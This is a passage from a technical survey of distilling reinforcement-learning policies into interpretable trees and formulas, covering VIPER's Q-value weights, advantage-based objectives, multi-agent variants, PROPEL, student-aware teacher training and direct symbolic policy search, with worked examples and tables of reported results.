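Sources differ on how to compute the weight. The Safe RL Team's reimplementation of VIPER subtracts the lowest Q-value from the highest, which gives the same result as the original formula whenever the teacher picks the action with the highest Q-value. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the weight as the average Q-value minus the lowest, which can rank states in the wrong order. For example, one state might have one action worth 10 and three worth 0, while another has three worth 10 and one worth 0. Choosing at random loses 7.5 on average in the first state and 2.5 in the second, but their weights are 2.5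 and 7.5. The original formula gives both states a weight of 10.

Some teachers have no Q-values, because policy-gradient training can produce a network that outputs only action probabilities. Bastani and colleagues then substitute

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi_T(a\mid s)$$

The idea comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for randomness as well as for return. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. The difference between two actions' log-probabilities is therefore the difference between their Q-values, divided by $\alpha$. A teacher that pushes right with probability 0.9 gives the state a weight of $\log 0.9-\log 0.1=2.2$, and one that pushes right with probability 0.999 gives it 6.9.

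A network trained only to maximize return doesn't necessarily follow this formula. Even a tiny advantage, repeated over many updates, can push an action's probability close to 1. If a cart-pole network gives its preferred action a probability of 0.999 both near upright and at eleven degrees, both states get a weight of 6.9, and the weights no longer distinguish the critical state.

### How much the weights help

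The best evidence for the weights comes from Atari Pong, where Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a version of DAgger that used the plain disagreement loss. They grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. The score is the player's points minus the opponent's over 21 rounds.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
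| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that VIPER's trees are smaller because they are accurate in critical states. This fits Pong, where most paddle movements can be corrected later but a wrong one just before the ball arrives loses the point. The tree that plays Pong perfectly still has 384 comparisons, far too many for a person to keep in mind.

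Bastani and colleagues also copied a network that controls the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, into a tree. The tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4%, but it had 9,757 nodes. They don't report a score for an unweighted tree on this task, so the result shows only that a very large tree can copy the network well.

A referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the work, found it unclear how common tasks with critical states are. Later comparisons suggest the weights don't always help. On cart-pole, Garrido-Merchán used the same DAgger procedure to fit ordinary CART trees and trees with VIPER's resampling. The trees with resampling earned about 3 points less on average.

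In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested VIPER's weighted resampling on states that the teacher, not the student, had visited. They fitted trees of six sizes on cart-pole, MountainCar and Acrobot. Averaged over ten runs, the weighted trees scored higher than plain behavioural cloning in 3 of the 18 comparisons, the same in 2 and lower in 13.

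A likely reason is that the teacher's record contains few critical states, so the resampled training set repeats a handful of them and leaves out many ordinary ones. Full VIPER keeps adding new critical states from the student's own failures.

### Trees that work as a team

When several trees act together, the cost of a mistake also depends on what the others do. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, found that applying VIPER to each agent separately gives poor teamwork, because each tree trains alongside the original networks rather than the other trees. MAVIPER averages the cost of an agent's worst action over the possible actions of the others, and grows all the trees together, one level at a time. As they grow, it predicts what the finished trees will do and discards examples in which too few agents would act correctly. In one task, two defenders must cover two targets so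 that an intruder can't tell which one is real. Averaged over five types of intruder, MAVIPER's trees of depth 4 succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for separately trained trees and 89% for the networks. The separately trained defenders both relied mostly on the position of the real target, while MAVIPER's defenders usually attended to one target each.

MAVIPER did less well at controlling traffic lights. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) simulated seven intersections in Ingolstadt, where MAVIPER left longer queues than separately trained trees did. Their alternative, HYDRAVIPER, averages Q-values over a team and weights each state by how much higher that average is for the teacher's joint action than for the worst joint action. All the trees in the team then train separately on the same resampled examples. HYDRAVIPER's average queue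 length was 19.8, compared with 24.3 for MAVIPER and 23.0 for the networks. On a navigation task, it matched MAVIPER's result in under four minutes instead of almost six hours. HYDRAVIPER also collects training episodes differently and concentrates its test runs on the most promising trees, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

### Scoring every action by its advantage

VIPER changes how many votes each example has, but a leaf still chooses among the actions the teacher took. Suppose a small tree must put two equally common states in one leaf:

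| State | Q(left) | Q(straight) | Q(right) | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 0 | left |
| Y | 0 | 9 | 10 | right |

VIPER gives both states a weight of 10, so a leaf that covers both outputs "left" or "right" and loses 10 in one of them. Going straight would lose only 1 in each state, but no weighting of the teacher's labels can make the leaf choose it, because the teacher never goes straight.

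Li and colleagues replace agreement with the teacher's advantage. Their first objective is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{s\in D}-A^{\pi_T}(s,\pi(s))$$

where $D$ is a set of states that the teacher visited. For the leaf above, "left" and "right" each have a total cost of 10 and "straight" has a cost of 2, so the tree goes straight.

If $D$ came from the student's own episodes, the sum would measure the student's lost return, by the performance difference identity. Because $D$ contains the teacher's states, each term needs a correction factor equal to how often the student visits the state divided by how often the teacher does. Li and colleagues set this factor to 1, which they justify for a tree of unlimited size trained on unlimited data, because such a tree would behave almost exactly like the teacher.

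They also had to change how the tree chooses its splits. If "left" is the lowest-cost action in a leaf and in both halves of every possible split, no split reduces the cost, and the choice becomes arbitrary. They therefore calculate each action's share of the total cost and look for splits that make these shares more unequal within each half, so that later splits may be able to reduce the cost.

The first objective works badly for small trees, so their second adds a cloning penalty:

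$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{s\in D}\Big(-A^{\pi_T}(s,\pi(s))+\alpha\,\mathbf 1\big[\pi(s)\neq\pi_T(s)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the average returns on cart-pole, where the teacher earned the maximum of 200. All the trees were trained on the teacher's states. The size limits appear to be limits on the number of comparisons.

| Size limit | Cloning | VIPER's weights | Advantage only | Advantage and penalty |
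|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

A tree with three comparisons drops the pole almost at once when it is trained on the advantage alone. In most of the states in the teacher's record, a wrong push does almost no harm if the teacher makes the next one, so training puts little weight on getting those states right. But the tree makes the later pushes too, and its errors soon add up until the pole leans further than it ever did in the record. The cloning penalty keeps the tree closer to the teacher in ordinary states, so it is less likely to drift into states outside the record.

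Li and colleagues report that their methods earned the highest return in 15 of 18 settings across the three tasks. But they compared four variants of their method with one version of cloning, and chose $\alpha$ from five values based on return. The version in the last column earned more than cloning in 11 settings, the same in 1 and less in 6. On Acrobot, every cloned tree outscored the teacher, so the teacher's advantages did not reliably indicate the best action there.

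The evidence from Pong is stronger. With trees limited to size 80, VIPER trained only on the teacher's states scored −7.6, while the advantage method scored 21.0. Standard VIPER roughly matched the advantage method, but only by also training on the student's own states. In a commercial fighting game, the version with the penalty earned 195.2, compared with 187.7 for cloning and 194.2 for the network. In a driving simulator, it earned 16.0, compared with 15.4 for cloning, with a reported spread of about 7.

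The network for the driving task had no Q-values, so Li and colleagues calculated the advantages from its action probabilities. Under their maximum-entropy formula, an action's advantage is $\log\pi_T(a\mid s)$. Training then favours actions the network gives a high probability, which makes the method more like imitation again.

Copying the Q-values and choosing the action with the highest one works much worse. Li and colleagues fitted regression trees to the Q-values, and the resulting policies never scored above 26.4 on cart-pole. On MountainCar and Acrobot, they got the worst possible score at every tree size. This is probably because squared error gives almost no weight to the small differences in Q-values that determine the move, which is the explanation Rusu and colleagues gave for Breakout.

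### Why the advantage needs a cloning penalty

A bound on the student's return gives a formal reason for combining the two terms. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, adapt it from earlier work on improving policies safely. For rewards of at most 1 per step, it reads

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_T)\ \ge\ \sum_s d^{\pi_T}(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_T}(s,a)\ -\ \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D(\pi,\pi_T)^2$$

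where $D$ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The sum is the teacher's advantage for the student's actions, averaged over the teacher's states. The last term allows for the student visiting other states, which it can do only if it acts differently from the teacher.

Their method, EXPLAIN, maximises the advantage minus a penalty based on this difference:

$$\sum_{s\in D}\sum_a\Big(\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_T}(s,a)-\eta\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_T(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big)$$

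Here $D$ is again a fixed set of states that the teacher visited. The method never runs the student during training and doesn't need to query the teacher again. The student gives each action a score that is linear in the state variables and turns the scores into probabilities, so ordinary gradient steps can train it.

The bound explains the form of the objective but guarantees little about the result. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the squared difference is 495,000, but Dispoto and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.01 or 0.001. A penalty as large as the bound requires would outweigh the advantage and turn the method back into cloning.

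Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on an inverted pendulum with 100 numbered actions. The force on the cart goes through two full sine cycles as the action number rises, so several different actions push the cart in almost the same way. Cloning penalises the student for choosing an equivalent action, while the advantage shows that the choice makes no difference. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, adding the advantage gave a higher average return and less variation between runs than cloning alone. They designed the task to have this property, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often real tasks need it. On MountainCar with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, cloning alone was enough.

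The third task was trading a financial asset. Most of the time the price hardly moves and the action barely matters, but occasional large moves decide most of the profit. The teacher was a set of boosted trees, not a neural network. The linear student amounted to a simple rule, which was to buy when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and to bet on a fall when it is smaller. The rule made a profit, but the simulation left out transaction costs, which would greatly reduce the profit of a rule that always holds a position.

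### Using values to decide where the student needs detail

Q-values can also guide the student's structure while the loss remains plain imitation. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the states into regions, each with its own linear formula for the action. Each region contains all the states closest to its reference point. The method fits each formula to the teacher's actions, then uses the teacher's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to evaluate the actions the formulas produce. It adds new regions where these Q-values are lowest.

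They compared this with adding regions at random, over 20 runs per task.

| Task | Teacher | Guided: return | Guided: regions | Random: return | Random: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 | 91.9 | 14 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 | 160.8 | 152 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 | 195.1 | 364 |

On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the guided students scored higher with a third as many regions. On the other two tasks, they scored slightly lower with far fewer regions. Because the numbers of regions differ, the comparison doesn't show whether the critic chose better places.

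A low Q-value is also a poor sign that the student is making a mistake. A lander that is about to crash has a low Q-value for every action, including the teacher's. Subtracting the Q-value of the student's action from that of the teacher's action would exclude such states and leave those where a better formula could help.

### Weighting by how well things turned out

Some methods weight examples by the return that followed instead of by Q-values. Bruninx and colleagues did this for the additive model of wind farm control whose terms they had chosen with experts. The loss is

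$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\omega(g_i)\,(a_i-\hat a_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the network's action, $\hat a_i$ the student's, $g_i$ the return for that quarter-hour, and $\omega$ a function that turns returns into positive weights. The states all come from the network's own record.

The weighting left $R^2$ at 0.57 but reduced the cost from 0.63 to 0.58 euros per megawatt per quarter-hour. The errors were about as large as before overall, but they came at times when errors cost less. The weighting closed about 12% of the gap to the network's cost of 0.21, much less than the extra terms of the full additive model did. Costs in single quarter-hours ranged from −73 to 193, so some of the 0.05 improvement in the six-month test could be luck.

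A good outcome doesn't mean that the decision mattered. Consider two quarter-hours with invented profits:

| Quarter-hour | Profit, right action | Profit, wrong action | Weight by outcome | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price, plenty of wind | 100 | 99 | high | 1 |
| Less wind than promised | −10 | −200 | low | 190 |

Weighting by return gives the first quarter-hour more weight in the student's training, although the action there hardly matters. Bruninx and colleagues noticed part of this problem, which is that every controller loses money in some periods. They therefore weight by the network's profit minus the profit of a simple rule common in the industry, which changes the farm's output only when the price passes a threshold.

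This corrects the first row, because the simple rule would also earn about 100 there. It corrects the second row only if the simple rule chooses the wrong action. If the rule chooses the right action, the difference is zero and the quarter-hour gets no extra weight, even though a mistake would lose 190. All the minutes in a quarter-hour also share one weight, even if only one of them decided the result.

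The comparison with a simple rule has one advantage over VIPER's weights, which are computed as if the teacher's action were right. Examples where the network did worse than the rule count for less, so the student copies fewer of the network's poor decisions. Bruninx and colleagues mention the critic's Q-values as another possible source of weights but didn't test them.

### Errors in the Q-values

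A critic is most accurate for states and actions that came up often in training. VIPER's weight depends on the Q-value of the worst action, which a good teacher has mostly stopped taking. The students also reach states that the teacher rarely visits, and these are often the states where an accurate estimate of a mistake's harm matters most.

Random errors in the Q-values tend to inflate the weight, because it subtracts the lowest estimate from a high one. Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 10, and the critic's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The true weight is 0, but the highest estimate exceeds the lowest by 4.1 on average. With 18 actions, the most an Atari game offers, the average difference is 7.3. States where the critic is unreliable therefore tend to get extra weight, even if the choice of action doesn't matter there.

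One remedy is to keep training the critic on the states that the student reaches. *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026) tried this on robot tasks, with a large neural network as the student, and compared it with a fixed critic and with no value weighting. The results favoured the updated critic. The study also found that labelling the student's own states, as DAgger does, helped more than recording extra episodes from the teacher.

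### When the teacher's route is too hard for the student

Accurate Q-values are not enough either. Vos and Verwer gave VIPER exact Q-values, and it still lost most of the reward in the largest Frozen Lake environment. Exact Q-values measure the reward the teacher would get after an action, and a less capable student may get much less.

Suppose a teacher comes to a fork. A narrow bridge leads to a prize of 10, and a safe detour leads to a prize of 6. The teacher never slips, so its Q-values are 10 for the bridge and 6 for the detour. The student is a coarse tree that slips with probability 0.2 on each of the bridge's five steps, and a slip ends the episode with nothing. If it takes the bridge, its expected return is

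$$10\times0.8^5=3.3$$

The student should take the detour, but the teacher's Q-value is still higher for the bridge, so VIPER labels the fork "bridge" in every round, with a weight of 10 − 6 = 4. Running the student doesn't help, because a student that follows this label only adds more states on the bridge to the training data.

Scoring the actions by advantage doesn't help either if the states come from the teacher. Choosing the detour adds 4 to the loss. Each step of the bridge adds 2, because the student has a one in five chance of losing a prize of 10. The teacher's record contains all five steps, so they add 10 whichever way the student goes at the fork. If the states come from the student instead, the steps count only if it takes the bridge, and only until it slips.

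| Student's choice | Loss on the teacher's states | Loss on the student's own states | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Detour | 14 | 4 | 6 |

The penalty for each mistake is correct, and the penalties over the states the student visits add up to the return it loses. Training goes wrong because it treats the states as fixed, when the student's choice at the fork determines whether it faces the bridge. A cloning penalty makes this worse by further penalizing the student for leaving the teacher's route.

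The accuracy the student needs depends on the task. If it slipped on 9% of steps, the bridge would be worth 6.2 and the teacher's advice to take it would be right. At 10%, the bridge would be worth 5.9 and the detour would be better. The right choice therefore depends on the student's own Q-values, which change whenever training changes the student.

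## Can the teacher be adapted, or the student improved after copying?

Training the teacher network to avoid behaviour the student can't reproduce can help, and so can training the student on reward after it has copied the teacher. The best evidence is for repeating a cycle in which a network corrects a program and a new program then copies the corrected behaviour. All these methods need more training than plain copying, and researchers have tested some of them only on neural-network students.

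### Searching for a program near the network

The accelerator program in the first section came from neurally directed program search (NDPS), which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has six steps:

1. Train a network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. Build a pool of programs that imitate this record closely, drive with each, and start from the one that earns the most reward.
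3. Drive a lap with the current program, label the readings it meets with the network's actions, and add them to the record.
4. Generate programs that differ slightly from the current one, by removing its constants and some of its expressions and filling the gaps in other ways, shorter ones first.
5. Choose constants for each new program, and keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's over the whole record.
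6. Measure the reward of this program over a lap. Go back to step 3 unless the reward has stopped improving.

The search in step 5 compares programs by their distance from the network. NDPS uses reward only to pick the starting program and to decide when to stop searching. It is therefore close to DAgger with a program search inside it. It corrects the choice of training states, which takes about two laps per round, but it still penalizes a harmless deviation as much as a dangerous one of the same size.

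Verma and colleagues tested the method on two tracks, removing one component at a time. The table gives lap times in seconds. A dash means that twelve hours of search found no program that could finish.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 54.3 | 109.7 |
| NDPS | 61.6 | 158.9 |
| NDPS, no if-statements | 61.6 | 165.1 |
| Program search without a network | 127.1 | – |
| NDPS, network's laps only | – | – |
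| NDPS, any program allowed | – | – |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. The network clearly helped the search, but people also helped by restricting the search to programs that switch between PID controllers. Without that restriction, the search failed on both tracks even with the network's help.

The ranking reversed on four tracks that neither had trained on. The network crashed on all of them, while the programs finished every one. The programs also steered much more smoothly.

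*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) combines a similar search with DAgger on a pendulum swing-up task, and its programs did almost as well as the policies they copied. But programs found by search can also earn less reward than the network. On cart-pole, two ways of choosing the constants in NDPS gave returns of 183 and 143, compared with the network's 198.

### Correcting the program and copying the correction

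NDPS never changes the network. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to improve the current program instead. Their method, PROPEL, adds the network's output $f(s)$ to the program's action:

$$h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$$

The number $\lambda$ limits the size of the correction. Each round has two steps. The update step holds the program $\pi$ fixed and trains $f$ by policy gradient, so that the corrected policy $h$ earns more reward. The projection step uses $h$ as the teacher and fits a new program to it with DAgger. The next round trains a new correction for the new program.

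This is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods for optimising under a constraint. Gradient steps can't move from one program to another, but they can move through the larger space of all functions from states to actions. There, the gradient of the return gives the direction in which to change the action in each state. In the simplest version, one round is

$$h_t=\pi_{t-1}+\eta\,\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert\pi-h_t\rVert^2$$

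where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\Pi$ the set of allowed programs.

A small example shows how a method can take reward into account while still copying by squared error. Suppose one leaf of a tree covers two equally common states, X and Y. In X the best force is +3, and a force that is off by $e$ loses $10e^2$ points. In Y the best force is −3, and the same error loses only $e^2$ points. A student that copies the best policy outputs the average, 0, and loses 90 + 9 = 99 points over the two states.

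At a starting force of 0, the gradient is +60 in X and −6 in Y, so a gradient step with $\eta=0.01$ changes the forces to +0.6 and −0.06. The projection averages them to 0.27. Repeating the step and projection raises the force to 2.45, where the total loss is 32.7, the lowest possible with one force for both states. This works even though the projection weights both states equally, because the gradient has already moved the force further in the state where errors increase the loss more.

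This works only if the correction is small. If the network trained until $h$ was perfect, $h$ would output +3 and −3, and the projection would return to 0 in every round. Small corrections also help at the fork in the previous section, where a clumsy student should avoid the narrow bridge. A slightly corrected student still slips often, so the detour still earns more reward and the update favours the detour. A fully corrected student would cross safely, and the next student would copy a crossing it can't manage.

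Verma and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average program over $N$ rounds:

$$J(\pi^*_\Pi)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}J(\pi_t)\Big]=O\Big(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1N+\varepsilon}+\beta\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\beta$ measures their systematic error, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the program the projection finds and the correct one. The left side compares the programs with the best program in the class rather than with a network, so the guarantee limits the imitation cost directly. More rounds shrink only the $1/N$ term, so the loss from noisy gradients combined with an imperfect program search remains.

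The proof assumes that averaging the actions of two policies never gives a lower return than the average of their returns. The car at the fork in the road violates this assumption, because steering left and steering right both succeed, but their average hits the barrier. The set of programs must also include averages of its members. Verma and colleagues meet this condition by allowing random mixtures of programs, but PROPEL returns only the last program. The proof therefore explains why the method could work but doesn't guarantee a result on a race track.

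"Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning" tests PROPEL with programs and regression trees, and compares it with NDPS and VIPER, which copy a finished network. The table shows the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs and the share of runs that crashed.

| Track | Network | NDPS | PROPEL program | VIPER | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 84 (24%) | 78 (4%) |
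| E-Road | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 88 (28%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 111 (40%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) | crash (68%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) | crash (92%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the network, since copying a network that can't finish a lap produces a program that can't either. PROPEL avoided this partly because its first program was a simple hand-written controller that finished every track, though it took between 244 and 403 seconds.

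When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the trained networks instead, the resulting programs crashed on the two hardest tracks as often as the networks did. On G-Track, the programs still improved on NDPS, lapping in 98 seconds and crashing in 12% of runs. On Aalborg, they were faster than NDPS but crashed more often, in 48% of runs. The alternation makes programs faster, but the low crash rates on the hard tracks depend on a safe starting program.

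The pendulum task gives a cleaner comparison because the network was good. The network scored −133, NDPS's program −436 and PROPEL's program −188. If both methods searched the same set of programs, at least 248 points of NDPS's 303-point loss relative to the network were due to imitation. With trees, VIPER scored −394, while PROPEL scored −139, almost as good as the network.

The drawback is that PROPEL requires repeated training. The networks in the table trained for 600 episodes per track, whereas PROPEL trains a new correction in every round and then runs DAgger. It avoids some driving by keeping the states from earlier rounds and relabelling them with the latest corrected policy.

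### Training a network that is easier to copy

A designer can also simplify the network before anyone copies it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, do this with tree regularisation. They fit a decision tree to the network's current predictions, calculate the average number of comparisons the tree makes per example, and add this number to the network's loss, so a network that needs a larger tree gets a higher penalty. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) adds that the settings for the tree's accuracy must stay fixed, because otherwise a crude tree could make a complicated network look simple.

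Fitting a tree provides no gradient for the network's weights, so Wu and colleagues train a second, small network that takes the main network's weights and predicts how many comparisons the tree makes. They then send the gradient through this predictor.

The experiments covered medical prediction and speech recognition, not control. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples. At the same tree size, the regularised networks were more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data. But that comparison uses the network's accuracy, not the accuracy of the tree that would replace it. Fidelity at this level can also be too low for control, as it was for the nine-rule list on cart-pole.

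In control, the designer would subtract the penalty from the teacher's return. The student's total loss would then be the reward the teacher loses by becoming simpler, plus the reward lost in copying it. The penalty is worthwhile only if it reduces the copying loss by more than the teacher loses. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that such penalties reduce accuracy somewhat and contribute little to interpretability by themselves, because a person still needs the extracted tree to understand the network.

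The extra work is mostly computation, since the trees can use states that the teacher visits anyway. Wu and colleagues report that training takes less than twice as long as with an ordinary penalty. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) reports that it takes 30 to 70 times as long as with the paper's own, simpler penalty, though on three small datasets.

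### Training a teacher that takes the student into account

A network can be simple and still do things that a particular student can't copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, therefore train both together and penalise the teacher for disagreeing with the student. The teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_S(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

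where $\pi_S$ is the student and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The idea comes from the bound by Xu, Li and Yu, which says that a student does well if its teacher earns a high return and the two rarely disagree. Earlier methods reduced the disagreement by changing only the student. Here, training also steers the teacher away from states where they disagree and moves its actions in the remaining states closer to the student's.

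The students in this study were not interpretable. In the two robot tasks, they were neural networks that received camera images, while the teachers received the exact positions of objects. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, which also trains both policies, calls such teachers "inimitable". A small tree has a similar problem copying its teacher, but neither study tested one.

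In one maze, a path leads through lava to the goal, but the student can't tell the path from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the path, and students that copy it by behavioural cloning or DAgger fail. With the penalty, the teacher walks around the maze instead, and the student reaches the goal in every test.

The penalty also improved results on harder tasks. When a drone had to fly between pillars, the penalty led the teacher to point the camera in the direction of flight. The student succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 38% without the penalty and 8% with DAgger, though every teacher succeeded in more than 98%. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, the student succeeded in 77% to 95% of runs, depending on the weight of the penalty, compared with 61% when the teacher was trained without regard to the student and 34% with DAgger.

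Messikommer and colleagues attribute much of the improvement over DAgger on the drawer task to a final layer that the teacher and student networks share, which a decision tree lacks. Rendering camera images is slow, so they also trained an extra network to predict the student's actions from the teacher's inputs. A tree that reads the same variables as the teacher wouldn't need this network, since its action can be computed directly from those inputs. Its leaves would have to give every action some probability, because the KL divergence is infinite when the student gives zero probability to an action that the teacher might take.

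The penalty also measures disagreement, not lost reward. At the fork with the bridge, suppose the student chooses the teacher's action with probability 0.8 on each of the five steps. The divergence is $-\ln 0.8=0.22$ per step, or 1.1 over the whole bridge. With $\lambda=1$, the teacher's objective is 10 − 1.1 = 8.9 for the bridge and 6 for the detour, so the teacher still crosses the bridge, although the student earns only 3.3 there. The teacher takes the detour only if $\lambda$ is above 3.6.

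For these two prizes, a weight of 7.8 would make the teacher choose the route that is better for the student at any slip rate. If the detour were worth 3 instead of 6, the right weight would be 5.8. A single weight can't suit every decision in a task, so the designer has to try several and compare the students' returns.

Messikommer and colleagues gave all methods the same number of environment interactions, including those used to train the teacher, so the benefit did not come from extra interactions. But the method has to train the teacher again alongside the student, so someone who has only a finished network cannot use it.

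### Tuning the finished student on reward

The simplest remedy is to change the copy slightly and check whether the return improves. Garrido-Merchán's successful edits to the KeyDoor rules worked this way. Ringer and Tokic prune a copied tree in steps and measure the reward after each one, which shows how small the tree can become before it loses reward. Pruning can remove a useless comparison, but it can't add a missing one or move a threshold.

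Tuning on return removes the objective mismatch from this last stage, because return reflects the student's own mistakes in the states it reaches, but return is noisy. Suppose the return of a cart-pole tree varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50 steps, and moving one threshold would raise the average by 5. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 2.5 steps takes 800 episodes of each version, or up to 800,000 steps for a single comparison. Starting both versions from the same states reduces the noise, but a tree with many thresholds still needs many comparisons.

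Constants in a formula are easier to tune, because the output usually changes smoothly with them. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) applies this to video games with a method called DiffSES. The method first trains a network on the screen images with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It then detects the objects on the screen and fits one formula per action to the network's outputs, using the objects' positions and speeds. Only the third stage trains the formulas on reward, using evolution to change their structure and gradient steps to adjust their constants.

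This third stage replaces the network with formulas one output at a time. The first formula trains while the network supplies the other outputs, then the next formula takes over its output, and so on. Landajuela and colleagues also use a network to supply the outputs that don't yet have formulas. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, tuning all the formulas at once reduced the score from 20.2 to 6.4, and leaving out the gradient steps reduced it to 12.2. Neither test includes the score before tuning, so they compare ways of tuning but don't show how much reward tuning recovers.

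The finished formulas scored higher than the network on two of four games (1,256 against 966, and 421 against 383) and lower on the other two (3,549 against 4,580, and 191 against 208). But replacing the network gradually brings back a familiar problem, because the first formula trains while the network can still compensate for its mistakes and later has to work without the network.

*S-REINFORCE* (Dutta, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks similar, but it trains only the network on reward, and its formulas learn purely by imitating the network. The paper identifies the objective mismatch as a weakness of copying a finished network, so its method fits formulas while the network is still learning. On cart-pole, it fits a new formula to the network's action probabilities every tenth episode. For part of the training, the formula also controls the cart in every tenth episode, and the network learns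 from the result, with a correction because the formula chose the actions.

The network seems to benefit. It averaged 198 on cart-pole, compared with 189 for a network trained without formulas. These returns appear to be the network's, so they don't show how well the formula controls the cart. The best formula gives the probability of pushing left as

$$0.52-2s_3-0.595s_4$$

where $s_3$ is the pole's angle and $s_4$ its angular velocity. If the pole leans 0.2 radians to the right and is falling at 0.5 radians per second, the result is −0.18. Dutta and colleagues replace negative probabilities with 0.5, so the formula gives a high value to the wrong push just when the pole is about to fall. Squared error would hardly register this, because a good network seldom lets the pole get there. A few test episodes would show whether it matters, and tuning on reward could correct it.

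How much tuning a student needs after copying is clearest for small networks. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) copied a large network into smaller ones, then trained the smaller ones on reward for 20 million steps. That was 27% of the steps needed to train them directly, not counting the teacher's training. The medium-sized student reached the teacher's level, and the smallest one also improved. Decision trees may need more tuning than this, because policy gradients can't adjust their thresholds directly.

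Tuning can also get stuck near the copied policy. A student that has learned to cross the bridge earns a return of 3.3, and the detour would earn 6. But the teacher never took the detour, so the student had no examples of it to copy. If tuning changes only the choice at the fork, the student gets lost on the detour and earns nothing. If it changes only the actions on the detour, the return stays the same because the student never goes there. A search that accepts only improvements therefore keeps the bridge, unless it happens to change both parts of the tree at once.

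## Does training the interpretable policy directly on reward do better?

Direct optimisation trains a formula or tree on its own return, with no imitation loss. On some tasks it produces small trees that get far higher returns than distilled trees of similar size, but on others it brings no improvement. One well-known method usually fails on a grid of four cells. Training on return removes the objective mismatch, but good simple policies are still hard to find.

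### Choosing formulas by their return

The cart-pole formula $10s_3+s_4$ from the first section came from deep symbolic policy, the method that Landajuela and colleagues compared with plain regression. A recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time, writes candidate formulas symbol by symbol. With each operator placed before its inputs, the cart-pole formula is the sequence $+,\times,10,s_3,s_4$. The search repeats three steps:

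1. The network writes a batch of formulas.
2. Each formula controls the system for several episodes, and its average return becomes its score.
3. A gradient step changes the network so that it writes the best formulas more often.

The gradient passes through the probabilities of the symbols rather than the formula itself, so the method works even though a plus can't change gradually into a times. After training, the best formula is used as the policy, and the network that generated it is no longer needed.

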